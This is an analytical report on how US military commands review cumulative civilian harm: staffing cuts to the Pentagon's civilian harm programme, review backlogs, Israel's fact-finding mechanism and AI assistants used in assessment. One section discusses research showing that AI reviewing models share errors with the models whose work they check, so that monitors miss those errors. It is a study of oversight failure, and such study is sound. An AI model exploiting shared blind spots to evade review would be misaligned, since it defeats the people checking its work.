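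None of this happens unless someone is responsible for responding to the alarm. Suppose the running score reaches its limit on day 12 and a red mark appears on a screen that 40 people can open. The targeting staff assume that the assessment cell will deal with it. The assessment cell has sent its analysis to current operations, as the Instruction requires, and considers the matter closed. The civilian harm working group doesn't discuss it until day 19. By then there have been another 1,400 strikes, and the same fault has gone on killing people for a week, even though the tracker worked and everyone followed the policy.

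A command could prevent this by assigning every alarm to a named officer who must answer it in writing within, say, 12 hours. The officer could answer that the rise is due to chance or that the operation is worth the risk, as long as the officer signs the answer and the commander can see it. The number of unanswered alarms would then be the best single measure of whether the tracker was useful.

### Quarterly public reports

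The Instruction also requires combatant commands to publish a report at least every quarter on incidents that may have involved civilian casualties. Each incident gets a tracking number so that a family or journalist can follow it from one report to the next. Commands list the open cases, give the results of those they have finished, and briefly explain any conclusion that US forces were not responsible.

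A command can skip a quarterly report if it has no new, open or newly completed cases. Commanders may hold back details to protect secrets, investigations or privacy, or to avoid spreading disinformation. They must also consider "the risks of data aggregation", meaning that an enemy could combine harmless facts from many reports to work out how US forces operate. This concern is reasonable, but a commander could use it to withhold the information outsiders need to judge cumulative harm.

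Africa Command began publishing such reports in 2020, before the Instruction required them. The first covered 91 strikes and 27 alleged incidents, of which the command had closed 20 and seven were still open, according to Horn Observer's *US military sheds some light on civilian casualties from shadowy war*. Critics quoted in the article welcomed the report but objected that it left out dozens of strikes from before February 2019. The fifth report, for the quarter that ended in March 2021, added only two new reports of casualties, according to Garowe Online's *US army releases civilian casualty report on Al-Shabaab war in Somalia*.

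Because the 2020 report included the number of strikes, readers could work out that the command had received reports of about 30 alleged incidents for every 100 strikes. The Instruction does not require commands to publish the number of strikes. Without it, a reader who sees 27 incidents in one quarter and two in another cannot tell whether forces became more careful or attacked less often. Adding a total for strikes, rounded if necessary for security, would make the reports much more useful with little extra work.

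The invented campaign could carry out all 6,000 strikes and receive about 300 reports of harm before the first quarterly report was published, so even a complete report would come too late to correct it. Afterward, outside groups could still compare the report's tracking numbers with their own lists and send the command any cases it had missed, and Congress could ask what had happened to the cases that stayed open.

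## How the review roles were staffed, cut and defended

Every check on cumulative effects needs people to carry it out. By early 2025 the Pentagon had a little under 200 people working on civilian harm. When the Iran campaign began a year later, it had about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to Rose and Allam. Some of the programme's problems were older than the cuts. The commanders who opposed the cuts also disagreed with the people who made them about what the staff were for.

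### The posts the Pentagon planned

The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC 2024), an advocacy group, called the Action Plan "an unprecedented commitment" to changing US policy on civilian harm. The plan called for a small staff. The Department of Defense initially asked for 166 full-time posts, 86 of them at the 11 combatant commands, and expected to need more after a Department-wide staffing study.

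| Role | Posts requested for fiscal year 2023 | Expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | 2 at each of eight combatant commands | 4 at each command, and 4 at each subordinate command responsible for joint fires |
| Civilian Environment Team | 2 at each of nine combatant commands | 4 at each command, with more at subordinate commands |
| Assessment cell | 4 each at Central Command and Africa Command; 2 each at Special Operations Command and Cyber Command | A cell at every combatant command engaged in operations |
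| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 30 | 50 to 70 |

The plan's example of a four-person Civilian Environment Team includes only one civil engineer. If that person is on leave, the command may have no one who can work out what depends on a substation.

European Command and Indo-Pacific Command, which would probably run a large war against Russia or China, got no assessment cell posts in the first request. Such commands were meant to be ready to set up a cell when operations began. This saves money in peacetime, but a short war leaves little time to train a new cell.

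Central Command's share was 16 posts: seven response officers, one officer for work with allies and partners, two people on each of the two teams, and four in the assessment cell. Six of the response officers belonged to subordinate commands, which leaves ten posts at headquarters. That may be why The Intercept reported a fall from ten people to one, while Rose and Allam reported one from 16 to one.

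### Delays before 2025

The Department of Defense Inspector General gives the fullest account of the programme's progress. Its staff examined all 133 actions in the plan between October 2024 and September 2025. They sent questions to the Steering Committee, the commands, the military services and the intelligence agencies, and checked the documents they received in reply. They also visited the Center and Joint Special Operations Command and met civil society groups. Policy officials refused to let them observe a Steering Committee meeting or use the software that tracked progress, so the findings depend partly on what each office chose to send.

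The inspector general concluded that by February 2025 the Department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partially completed the other four, though an appendix gives six and five. "Mostly complete" is a weaker grade than it sounds. An action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the responsible offices had finished it or were on track, and an objective counted if more than half of its actions did. Suppose an objective has ten actions, each assigned to ten commands. If six commands are on track with the same six actions and nobody has started anything else, the objective counts as mostly complete, although only 36 of the 100 tasks are under way and none is finished.

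The military had still made progress. The Joint Staff had revised its main publications on targeting, planning and intelligence. Most combatant commands had appointed assessment coordinators and set up assessment cells, and half of them had drafted their own civilian harm policies. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, which held its first course in the autumn of 2023.

Hiring caused much of the delay. In the Department, 14 or 15 components had trouble finding qualified people (the inspector general gives both numbers). Civilian hiring was slow, and the Department had not created skill identifiers, the personnel-record codes for people's specialities, for the new work. The Center filled gaps with contractors. The Department of War's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* describes "a significant contractor footprint", although the Action Plan had advised the Department to avoid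 relying on contractors where practical. Contractors can start sooner than government employees, but letting a contract lapse is also easier than abolishing a government post.

Weak senior direction made the problems worse. The Steering Committee did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, the month of its last meeting, and some entries still named only "combatant commands". The Joint Staff disputed this criticism and said it had checked the commands' progress itself, but the inspector general found no new evidence in its reply.

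Two of the early shortcomings bear directly on cumulative effects. The Joint Staff's instruction on civilian harm omitted the standard questions that every assessment cell was supposed to answer, which makes results from different commands harder to combine. Only three of ten combatant commands could show that their operational plans even partly addressed the civilian environment.

The Pentagon also rejected a GAO recommendation to set goals for measuring the plan's effect. Officials could therefore count posts and policies but had no agreed way to show that the programme reduced harm, which made it hard to defend when opponents called it unnecessary.

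Most of the programme was on course in February 2025, though it would probably have finished late even without the cuts. The inspector general's staff thought at the time that ten of the 133 actions were at risk of missing the September 30 deadline, and that four might not do what the plan intended. By July they considered all 11 objectives at risk because offices had stopped work.

### How the programme shrank

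On the first day of the Trump administration, according to the Daily Herald, officials received an order to submit plans for the Center's "disestablishment", although formally closing it would require Congress to act. In February 2025, according to the inspector general, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Center. The Army also wanted to abolish the Action Plan and Instruction 3000.17. On May 29 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, and in June its budget estimates for the next fiscal year cut posts dealing with civilian harm across the Department.

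Much of the programme then disappeared without an announced decision. An official at one combatant command said that it had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The prospect of a cut was enough reason for a short-staffed command to move its civilian harm staff to other work.

The Center had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine (seven civilians and two military personnel) by the end of September. The Department of War describes this as a reduction of about two-thirds, but by its own figures the reduction was more than three-quarters. Some commands kept part of their staff. The Army stopped paying for red team instructors, and the Joint Staff and the Center began exploring whether a research centre at the University at Albany could train red teams instead.

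Knowledge of the work survived the cuts better than the posts did. During fiscal year 2025 the Center trained 212 people in the basics of civilian harm work, and in June it ran a week-long course to certify staff for assessment cells. It then produced a classified study of lessons from the Yemen campaign. Many of the people it trained presumably still work for the government, so a command that wanted to rebuild would not have to start from nothing. However, they may be hard to find quickly because their records lack skill identifiers.

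### What the law protects

The table separates the main duties by their source and by who can end them.

| Duty | Source | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Have a civilian casualty policy with certain contents, and a senior civilian who oversees compliance | Statute | Congress |
| Operate the Center and report on its work every year | Statute | Congress |
| Maintain assessment cells and coordinators and follow the assessment procedure | Instruction 3000.17 | The Secretary, provided that the new policy still meets the statute |
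| Maintain response officers, Civilian Environment Teams and dedicated red teams | Mainly the Action Plan | The Secretary |
| Pay for a particular number of posts | Annual budgets | The Secretary, within what Congress funds |

The policy must include a public way to submit allegations, uniform standards for recording data and reviewing allegations, and a means of sharing lessons. A Secretary who abolished the assessment cells would therefore still need someone to do much of their work. The inspector general mentions no statutory duty to keep a red team or to add up expected harm during a campaign.

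The Pentagon and its inspector general disagree about how much the two statutes require. The inspector general recommended that the policy office write a plan for complying with them, covering the people and tools it would need and the risks it was accepting. In December 2025 the policy chief, Elbridge Colby, replied that no such plan was necessary. He reasoned that the Department had named the senior civilian and that the Center still had full-time staff.

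The inspector general answered that the senior civilian must also oversee compliance, and that the Center has specific tasks to perform. This reading is more convincing, because Congress would have had little reason to list nine purposes for the Center if any office with a few employees satisfied the law. But the statutes, as the inspector general describes them, set no minimum staff, so it is hard to say at what point between 40 people and nine the Department would have stopped complying.

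The inspector general separately recommended that the Joint Staff work with the Center on sample guidance and training for the commands, including a model policy on positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that it already shared such material and that hurrying its five-phase process for lessons could lower quality. The inspector general classed both recommendations as unresolved and asked for fuller answers by June 12, 2026.

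Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict went further than the inspector general, telling The Intercept (2026) that the report "makes it clear" the Department was breaking the law and its own policies.

### "Redundant" or "more lethal"

Officials told Rose and Allam that Hegseth regarded the focus on civilian security as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". In a speech to generals and admirals, Hegseth promised to end "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's acting secretary made a more practical objection in February 2025, writing that the programme was redundant.

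There is a reasonable case for that view. US forces had lawyers, no-strike lists and collateral damage estimates long before 2022, and they must follow the law of war with or without a Center. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command and its subordinates had followed joint doctrine and their own procedures before strikes. New staff also cost money and take up commanders' time, and a red team that objects to a target may slow an attack.

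However, the same 2021 evaluation found gaps in how those commands documented civilian casualties, and following the procedures did not prevent the Kabul strike that August. The argument is weakest for cumulative effects. An extra reviewer for a single target may well duplicate the work of a lawyer or an analyst, but the older checks were never meant to determine the combined effect of 6,000 strikes.

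Rose and Allam reported that in early 2025 Hegseth polled commanders on three options: cut 65 per cent of the programme's staff, keep only a small central office, or eliminate the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut. The heads of the commands responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command also pressed to keep its 16 people, writing that cutting them would increase the risk of misidentifying targets and that the work had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal".

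The poll shows that no commander wanted to end the programme. It is weaker evidence that all of them wanted it at full size, because the poll did not offer that option. The reporters interpret the result as the nine protecting as much of the programme as they could, but some may have thought a smaller staff was enough.

Much of this account rests on memos that the reporters saw and on officials they do not name. WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) tells the same story, but it is based on an interview with one of the reporters, so it adds no independent support. Official documents match the account at several points. The Action Plan gives Central Command 16 posts and lists 11 combatant commands, which matches the number of answers in the poll. The inspector general confirms the Army's proposal and heard similar warnings from the Joint Staff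 and the commands, including that misidentified targets waste munitions. The Joint Staff asked for the inspector general's report to attribute those warnings to the Joint Staff alone.

In the quoted passages, the commanders' case lacks figures for how many targets the staff corrected or how many strikes they delayed. The staff sometimes argued against their commanders' own strikes, which makes it less likely that the commanders defended them simply to keep the staff they had. The strongest evidence would be a record of targets that a command dropped after the staff challenged them and later confirmed to be civilian.

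Nor is it certain that the missing staff would have prevented particular deaths. In April 2026, 11 senators linked the cuts to the Minab school strike. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who lost his job at the Center in 2025, told ProPublica he had thought about how things might have gone differently. But a small red team checking files at random would probably have missed the school, and nobody has shown that a fully staffed team would have caught it.

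### The proposal to bring part of it back

In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a single proposal, to restart the programme with 70 full-time people. This would be about three times the remaining staff and 35 per cent of the original programme, the size nine commanders had chosen more than a year earlier when they accepted a 65 per cent cut. Officials told Rose and Allam that the same commanders supported the proposal.

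Under the proposal, all regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. Officials expect the move to give the Center more influence and help it work more easily with the Navy and the Air Force. The move would also take the Center away from the service whose leaders wanted to close it.

Colby wrote that 35 per cent of the posts would be enough to handle investigations of civilian harm, reports to Congress and payments to victims. All of that work begins after someone has been hurt. The new teams might also include red-team analysts and civil engineers, but they do not appear in the reported justification. If every command got back 35 per cent of its posts, Central Command would have five or six people, although it had told the Pentagon that it needed at least nine.

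In late August the restoration was still only a possibility, and the Pentagon did not answer reporters' questions about it. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a multinational group on civilian protection that it had co-founded. The absence is a small sign that the restoration may not happen.

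The Instruction's future is also uncertain. It was still the Department's policy when the inspector general reported in May 2026, but Colby had ordered or endorsed a review to bring civilian harm policy into line with "current leadership's priorities and direction". The review was estimated to end on December 31, 2026.

Congress has so far had the most effect by not repealing the law requiring the Center, which was still in force a year after the Pentagon asked for its repeal. ProPublica reported that ten Democratic lawmakers led by Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth after the inspector general's report to defend the programme. A letter cannot compel a Secretary to hire anyone, but a budget law can direct money to specific work, which is why Hunke urged Congress to provide resources as well as oversight. In an earlier brief, Hunke pointed out that work on the Instruction began under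 the first Trump administration, which makes it harder to dismiss the policy as one party's project.

### Whether a role exists in practice

Bryant told The Intercept in July 2026 that the Center was still trying to do good work but had "little to no influence on or oversight or visibility on operations". Bryant has a grievance and no longer works there, so this is not conclusive. But a staffing table would not show the problem Bryant describes, because an office can have a director, a budget and nine employees without affecting any strike.

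Four things would show whether a review role is real.

| What to check | Good evidence | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Filled posts | A list of the people, their hours and their other duties | Central Command had one person when the Iran campaign began, and some of those left elsewhere worked part-time |
| Access to operations | Records showing that reviewers saw target files before the strikes | Central Command used its analysts in targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer; there is no similar account for Iran |
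| Data | Searchable records of strikes, estimates and reported harm | The Army stopped funding the shared database |
| A commander who must answer | Written objections with signed replies | The Action Plan does not require a reply to a red team's objection |

The number of posts is the easiest of these to inflate. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that it had two posts for civilian harm work and that its other staff handled the subject as a "collateral duty", meaning on top of their main jobs. Someone with two jobs will usually do the more urgent one first, and a study of a city's water supply is unlikely to seem urgent during a campaign.

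A role can also pass three of the checks and still be useless. Suppose the invented command has four red-team analysts who can open every file and search every strike record, but the targeting staff is free to ignore what they write. The analysts could identify the outdated population map on day 3, and the command could keep using it for another 27 days. Even two analysts with enough access to find the fault could get the map corrected if the commander had to answer them.

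An inspector or a congressional committee could test this by asking for the last ten objections that reviewers raised, the date of each reply, and what changed. A command that had carried out 6,000 strikes and could not produce ten such objections would need to explain why, however many reviewers it employed.

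## Whether review can keep pace

Even with full access to records and a commander who must answer its objections, a review cell can fall behind if reports of harm arrive faster than it can assess them. AI agents make this more likely because they let a command prepare more strikes without adding anyone to assess the results. The shortfall is easy to calculate for a hypothetical case, but real commands publish too little to calculate theirs. Still, their open cases suggest that review was slow even when there were few reports.

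### How a backlog grows

The number of reviewers a cell needs on duty each day is:

reports arriving per day × person-days of work per report

Suppose the invented command receives ten reports of civilian harm a day and each takes five person-days to assess. To keep up, it needs 50 reviewers working every day, which takes a staff of 70 if each has two days off a week. With ten reviewers on duty, it can finish only two reports a day, so the queue grows by eight reports a day.

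| Invented case | Reports received | Assessments finished | Reports waiting | Arrival date of the newest finished report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 100 | 20 | 80 | Day 2 |
| Day 20 | 200 | 40 | 160 | Day 4 |
| Day 30 | 300 | 60 | 240 | Day 6 |
| Day 150 | 300 | 300 | 0 | Day 30 |

The cell needs another 120 days after the last strike to clear its queue. The last column is the most worrying for cumulative effects. If the cell takes reports in order of arrival, then on the final day of the campaign it is only just finishing those from day 6. If a new model version started producing bad target files on day 8, the cell would first detect the problem around day 36, after the campaign had ended and no strikes remained to correct.

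The cell could avoid that problem without hiring anyone by assessing two reports chosen at random from each day's ten. It would still have 240 unassessed reports at the end of the campaign, but would have some evidence from every day.

Five person-days is an average, and a cell under pressure can lower it by sending fewer reports to full assessment. Suppose the initial review of a report takes half a day, and six reports in ten go on to a full assessment that takes another 7.5 days. The average is 0.5 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 5 days. If reviewers sent only two in ten forward, the average would fall to two days and 20 reviewers would be enough. The backlog would shrink without anyone learning more about who died. Anyone who judges a cell by its backlog should therefore also look at the share of cases it closes at the first stage, and have someone recheck a few of them if that share jumps.

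### Cases that wait for information

The Pentagon's annual casualty reports give dates but not hours of work, so they cannot be used to check the figure of five person-days. They do show long waits at much lower volumes. According to the Department of War, Africa Command acted on six reports of civilian harm in 2025, and three remained open in the department's account of that year. The command did not publish its report for the quarter that ended on March 31, 2025, until August. That report listed no new reports of harm, one closed assessment and one case carried over (U.S. Africa Command, 2025).

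With so few cases, a shortage of reviewers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and access to evidence probably matters too. By February 1, 2025, Central Command had settled at least six cases from the previous year in Iraq and Syria, but it was still assessing eight reports from Yemen. The Department of War said the information about one of the Iraqi strikes was good because the strike was near areas where forces were operating. US forces had no such access in Yemen. These numbers are small, and one of the six settled cases was an accident at a weapons range, which the forces reported themselves.

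The department's next annual report gives no outcome for those eight. It lists 15 pending incidents from the 2025 campaign in Yemen. In August, 15 months after that campaign ended, an official told The Intercept (2026) that they were still under review. Another official said the delay "doesn't bode well for the war in Iran".

Interviews with survivors can take a long time to arrange. At a workshop in November 2024, Central Command presented a case study of its first interview under the new civilian harm programme with a person harmed by US operations. The Department of War reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had helped assess whether the person was a civilian, advised on how to interview someone who had been through trauma, and put the command in touch with aid organisations.

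Extra reviewers do little to shorten the time an assessment spends waiting for information. Suppose each full assessment in the invented case takes 7.5 days of work and 60 days of waiting for images, interviews or another agency's reply. A cell of 50 could do all the work available to it and still not finish one full assessment during the 30-day campaign. To learn anything in time, the command would have to act on partial findings, such as by checking other files that used the same source as soon as a report looks plausible.

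### One investigation and 13,629 munitions

In May 2026, Admiral Cooper told senators that he knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used in Iran, Turse reported. It concerned the school in Minab, the only incident of civilian casualties Cooper said he was aware of. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about published reports that strikes had hit 22 schools and multiple hospitals, Cooper replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that," according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents by then.

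Dividing one by 13,629 does not give a rate of civilian harm, because the larger number counts weapons and one investigation can cover several of them. The command may also have had initial reviews or assessments under way that Cooper did not count. Airwars' total needs care too, because Israel was bombing Iran in the same war.

Central Command's 2025 campaign in Yemen is a better comparison. The command had assessed or was assessing 18 incidents from that campaign, in which the Yemen Data Project counted 339 US strikes. That is about five cases per 100 strikes, the same rate as in the invented campaign. At that rate, 13,500 strikes in Iran would have produced roughly 700 cases. Strikes may have been defined differently in the two counts, but even a tenth as many would be 70 cases. At an assumed five person-days each, 700 cases would take the one full-time specialist left at Central Command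 more than 14 years.

So there was probably only one investigation mainly because the command had taken up few cases, rather than because there were few. This does not establish that US forces caused any of the other reported deaths. But a commander's lack of knowledge is not strong evidence that nothing happened. Lewis and colleagues recount that, in discussions for a 2018 Joint Staff review, all the participating officers from the campaign against the Islamic State insisted they always knew when an operation had harmed civilians, but the data contradicted them.

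The figure from May is also out of date. In September the US military was reviewing a strike on a wedding that killed five people and wounded 67, according to *U.S. military reviewing deadly strike on Iranian wedding* (Ravid, 2026). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), lawmakers cited a Washington Post report that the wedding was hit when US Navy aircraft aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and one missed. The letter also mentions a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 21 civilians on the first day of the war. The department has denied responsibility for Lamerd, but weapons experts found damage consistent with a US missile. Disputes like this affect the count because a case leaves the US total once the command decides that someone else fired.

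Some reports never enter a review queue. Turse reported that after US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to give Southern Command its documentation of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the material to the Center, which by then had nine people. A command that cannot receive reports will have no backlog, even if it has done a great deal of harm.

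### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has a permanent body, the General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, that establishes the facts of what the IDF calls exceptional incidents. Commanders use its findings to decide on disciplinary steps, and military prosecutors use them to decide whether to open a criminal investigation. Its queue of cases from the war in Gaza is far longer than any the Pentagon has disclosed.

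By August 15, 2024, the military had referred 1,456 incidents to the mechanism, which had completed 11, according to freedom of information documents described in Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers*. Two years later, the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) reported that the mechanism had completed about 150 and passed them to prosecutors. At that rate of about six a month, the other 1,300 or so would take around 19 years, even if no new incidents had arrived after August 2024.

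That projection overstates the untouched work. In April 2025, The Jerusalem Post expected the military to report more than 1,000 preliminary reviews and put the number of deeper probes at about 350. It also estimated that 51 incidents had gone to the legal division, about 40 of which had skipped the mechanism's probe because they were so serious. Many of the 1,300 have probably had at least a first look, and some may have ended there, but the public figures do not show how many.

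Critics attribute the delay to more than workload. +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, by a staff member of the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din, argues that long reviews help the military deflect demands for criminal investigations until public attention fades. The military's guideline allows 30 days for a first assessment. In the five cases the military announced in August 2026, outcomes came about 18 months to nearly three years after the incidents.

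A badly understaffed office could have similar delays, so the delays alone cannot establish a motive. But Yesh Din also found extraordinary delays before October 2023, when the mechanism received 664 incidents in nearly a decade. Incidents arrived at more than 20 times that rate in the first ten months of the war. Since the mechanism was already slow at the lower rate, the volume of wartime cases cannot be the only cause. Staff numbers and the time each case spent at each stage would help show whether the mechanism lacked staff or the will to act.

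The ratios are even weaker evidence of whether soldiers broke the law. Of the 664 earlier incidents, 41 led to criminal investigations and one to a conviction. The military told The Independent that civilian deaths "generally do not, in and of themselves, raise a reasonable suspicion" of a crime, because they may result from lawful operations. That is legally correct, so a low prosecution rate could reflect lawful conduct, weak inquiries or both.

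What the queue does to learning is clearer from the five cases themselves. In four of them, the IDF describes or alleges some failure of coordination or information between troops and an aid or medical organisation:

- In November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint did not know that a Médecins Sans Frontières convoy had received final approval to move.
- In January 2024, there were alleged failures in coordinating the ambulance sent to rescue five-year-old Hind Rajab.
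- In February 2024, troops fired at a building without up-to-date information that Médecins Sans Frontières was using it.
- In April 2024, troops could not reach World Central Kitchen, and the organisation's armed escort had not been coordinated with the military. Israeli fire then killed seven of its workers.

In its statement, the military decided each case separately and did not discuss what the cases had in common. Three of the incidents happened before the World Central Kitchen strike, and rough findings on them within a few weeks might have prompted someone to check how details of aid convoys and buildings reached the troops.

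The military can act faster than the pace of its legal decisions suggests. Shortly after the World Central Kitchen strike, the chief of the general staff removed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders based on an initial examination. But disciplining officers for one incident does not necessarily fix a system that other units also use.

### What a 97 per cent saving would change

AI could shorten the work. In the Scarlet Dragon exercise, the Center's AI assistant cut the time needed to validate civilian information by 97 per cent. The assistant combines the Center's reference material with AskSage, the Army's general AI platform.

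Validating such information might mean confirming that a building on the map is still a clinic, which is only one part of a civilian harm assessment. Turse wrote that the assistant shortened the time to "produce civilian assessments", a broader description than the department's own. The result also measures only the speed of the work, not its accuracy.

Suppose validation takes two of the five days the invented cell spends on each assessment. A 97 per cent cut would reduce those two days to 0.06 and the whole assessment to 3.06 days, a 39 per cent reduction. The command would still need about 31 reviewers, and a cell of ten would end the campaign about 200 reports behind instead of 240.

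Speeding up validation further would hardly help, because three days of other work would remain. If a reviewer spent half a day checking the assistant's results on each report, the number of people needed would rise again to about 36. Ten people could keep up only if a full assessment took one day.

The saving would also disappear if agents increased the rate of strikes enough. With the assistant, 50 reviewers could handle about 16 reports a day. The hypothetical command would receive that many if it increased its strikes from 200 a day to about 330.

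AI is most promising for tasks whose results a person can check quickly. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that two reports describe the same explosion, or that a translation contains the right street name. A recommendation to close a case because no strike took place nearby is much harder to check, since the reviewer would have to search for a strike that the software did not find.

### When reviewer and agent share an error

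After the exercise, three other Army corps asked for improved versions of the assistant, which the department says are for better "targeting and operational decisions". This makes it more likely that the same tool will help prepare strikes and then review them, repeating its own errors in the review.

Research on language models suggests that the preparing and reviewing models will share errors even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent if they had guessed at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to err together. Larger and more accurate models also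 had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. If a command replaced its reviewing model with a better one, the new reviewer might therefore catch more errors overall but be more likely to miss those made by the command's best targeting agent.

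Neither study involved target files, and test questions leave out the databases and images on which a military assessment depends. Shared data may well be the larger danger in such an assessment. To see how much it matters, suppose that 60 of the invented campaign's 6,000 targets are wrong, and that the reviewing software catches 80 per cent of unrelated errors in tests.

| Source of the 60 errors (invented) | Missed by one reviewing model | Missed by two independent reviewing models |
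|---|---|---|
| None comes from data the reviewers share | 12 | 2.4 |
| Half come from a database the reviewers also use and cannot see past | 36 | 31.2 |

With the shared database, software that scored 80 per cent in testing catches only 40 per cent of the real errors. Adding a second model saves only about five more targets, because it cannot catch the 30 errors that come from the database.

Tests on past files with known errors could show whether reviews miss errors because of shared data or similar models. The command would run the reviewing model twice, once with the usual data and once with data from an independent source, then repeat both runs with another company's model. The second model is worth paying for if it catches errors that the first one missed in the same images, but not if only the new data reduces the misses.

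A command also needs to check what its reviewing software has read, because comparing two models' answers would not reveal a gap like the one in Anthropic's first search for security incidents.

### Ways to close the gap

AI assistance alone is unlikely to let review keep pace with operations, so a command has to give something up. The main options in the invented case are as follows.

| Option | What it would do | What it gives up |
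|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | 50 on duty each day would match the work | Scarce analysts and engineers whom other teams need |
| Random sampling of reports | Ten reviewers could fully assess two of each day's ten reports | Answers for the people behind the other eight |
| Wider-scale assessment | One estimate would cover a district or the whole campaign | Details of who died, and a basis for responding to each family |
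| Automated alarms | A rise in reports would prompt a check before any assessment is finished | Harm that nobody reports, and time spent on false alarms |
| Slower operations | At 40 strikes a day, ten reviewers would keep up | Military effect, and possibly lives that faster strikes would save |

Hiring more reviewers would be the most complete solution in theory, but it is the least practical one in a short war because 50 reviewers would be more than the Center employed at its height. A command could, however, train reservists or staff from other headquarters beforehand and call them in when a campaign begins.

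Adding reviewers also achieves little if nobody uses their work. Lewis and colleagues found that the rate of civilian harm rose year after year in the campaign against the Islamic State. The tracking cell's data showed the increase, but "the data did not influence the conduct of the campaign".

A cell of ten people can do better by dividing its work. Five could keep up with the ten reports that arrive each day, giving each a half-day initial review within about a day of its arrival. The other five could fully assess about 20 of the month's 180 reports that deserve it, choosing some at random and the rest from the deadliest cases. The command should keep the remaining 160 or so listed as open.

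This arrangement weakens the assessment of cumulative effects less than it appears to. An initial review can record the place, the type of building and the data source behind the strike. Those details are enough to show that three plausible reports in a week involve the same database. The records can trigger alarms, and the full assessments can test whether the alarms are right. A small cell could therefore search for common causes as reports arrive, even though it could not fully assess every death at that pace. But if reports doubled to 20 a day, the initial reviews alone would occupy all ten people.

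### When a slower pace costs lives

Limiting the pace of operations is the only option that reduces both the number of reports and the number of strikes a hidden fault can affect before someone finds it. It also faces the most serious objection, because delay can kill people too. Lewis and colleagues note that in a large war US forces would need rapid offensive capabilities and defences against enemy fire, and might have no safe areas to operate from. An adversary could then force a faster pace, and a commander who waited for reviewers might lose troops or leave a city under bombardment.

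Whether a slower campaign saves lives depends on a few numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose the campaign needs 6,000 strikes at any pace. At 40 a day it would last 150 days instead of 30. If enemy missiles kill five civilians a day until the end, 600 more civilians would die in the extra 120 days. Suppose also that the slower pace gives reviewers time to correct the outdated population map and so prevents 300 deaths from US strikes. The slower campaign would then result in 300 more deaths overall. It would result in fewer deaths only if the enemy killed fewer than 2.5 civilians a day (300 ÷ 120).

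This calculation favours speed in two ways. It assumes that enemy fire continues at the same rate until the last strike, although a commander would normally hit missile launchers first. If launchers made up 1,000 of the 6,000 targets, the command could strike them in the first five days at full pace, and slowing down afterward might lead to few additional deaths. It also assumes that the number of strikes is fixed. If agents keep finding new targets to fill each day's capacity, a higher pace produces more strikes in the same 30 days and does not end the war any sooner.

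Forces have slowed individual strikes without slowing a whole campaign. Lewis and colleagues describe "tactical patience", in which troops who were not in immediate danger took extra time to confirm a target and check for civilians. They also describe Shift Cold, in which planners chose an empty place near the target before a strike, and the crew steered the bomb there if civilians appeared after its release. Shift Cold worked only with laser-guided bombs, because the Pentagon never acquired the same ability for other types.

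A command could apply the same distinction to its queue by recording the latest time at which a strike on each target would still be useful. Suppose 30 of the invented command's 200 daily targets are launchers or vehicles that may fire or move within hours, and the other 170 are buildings that will still be there next week. When initial reviews fall more than two days behind, the command could hold back some of the 170 and keep striking the 30. If officers began marking nearly every warehouse as urgent, a reviewer could check those deadlines against how long each building had already been on the target list.
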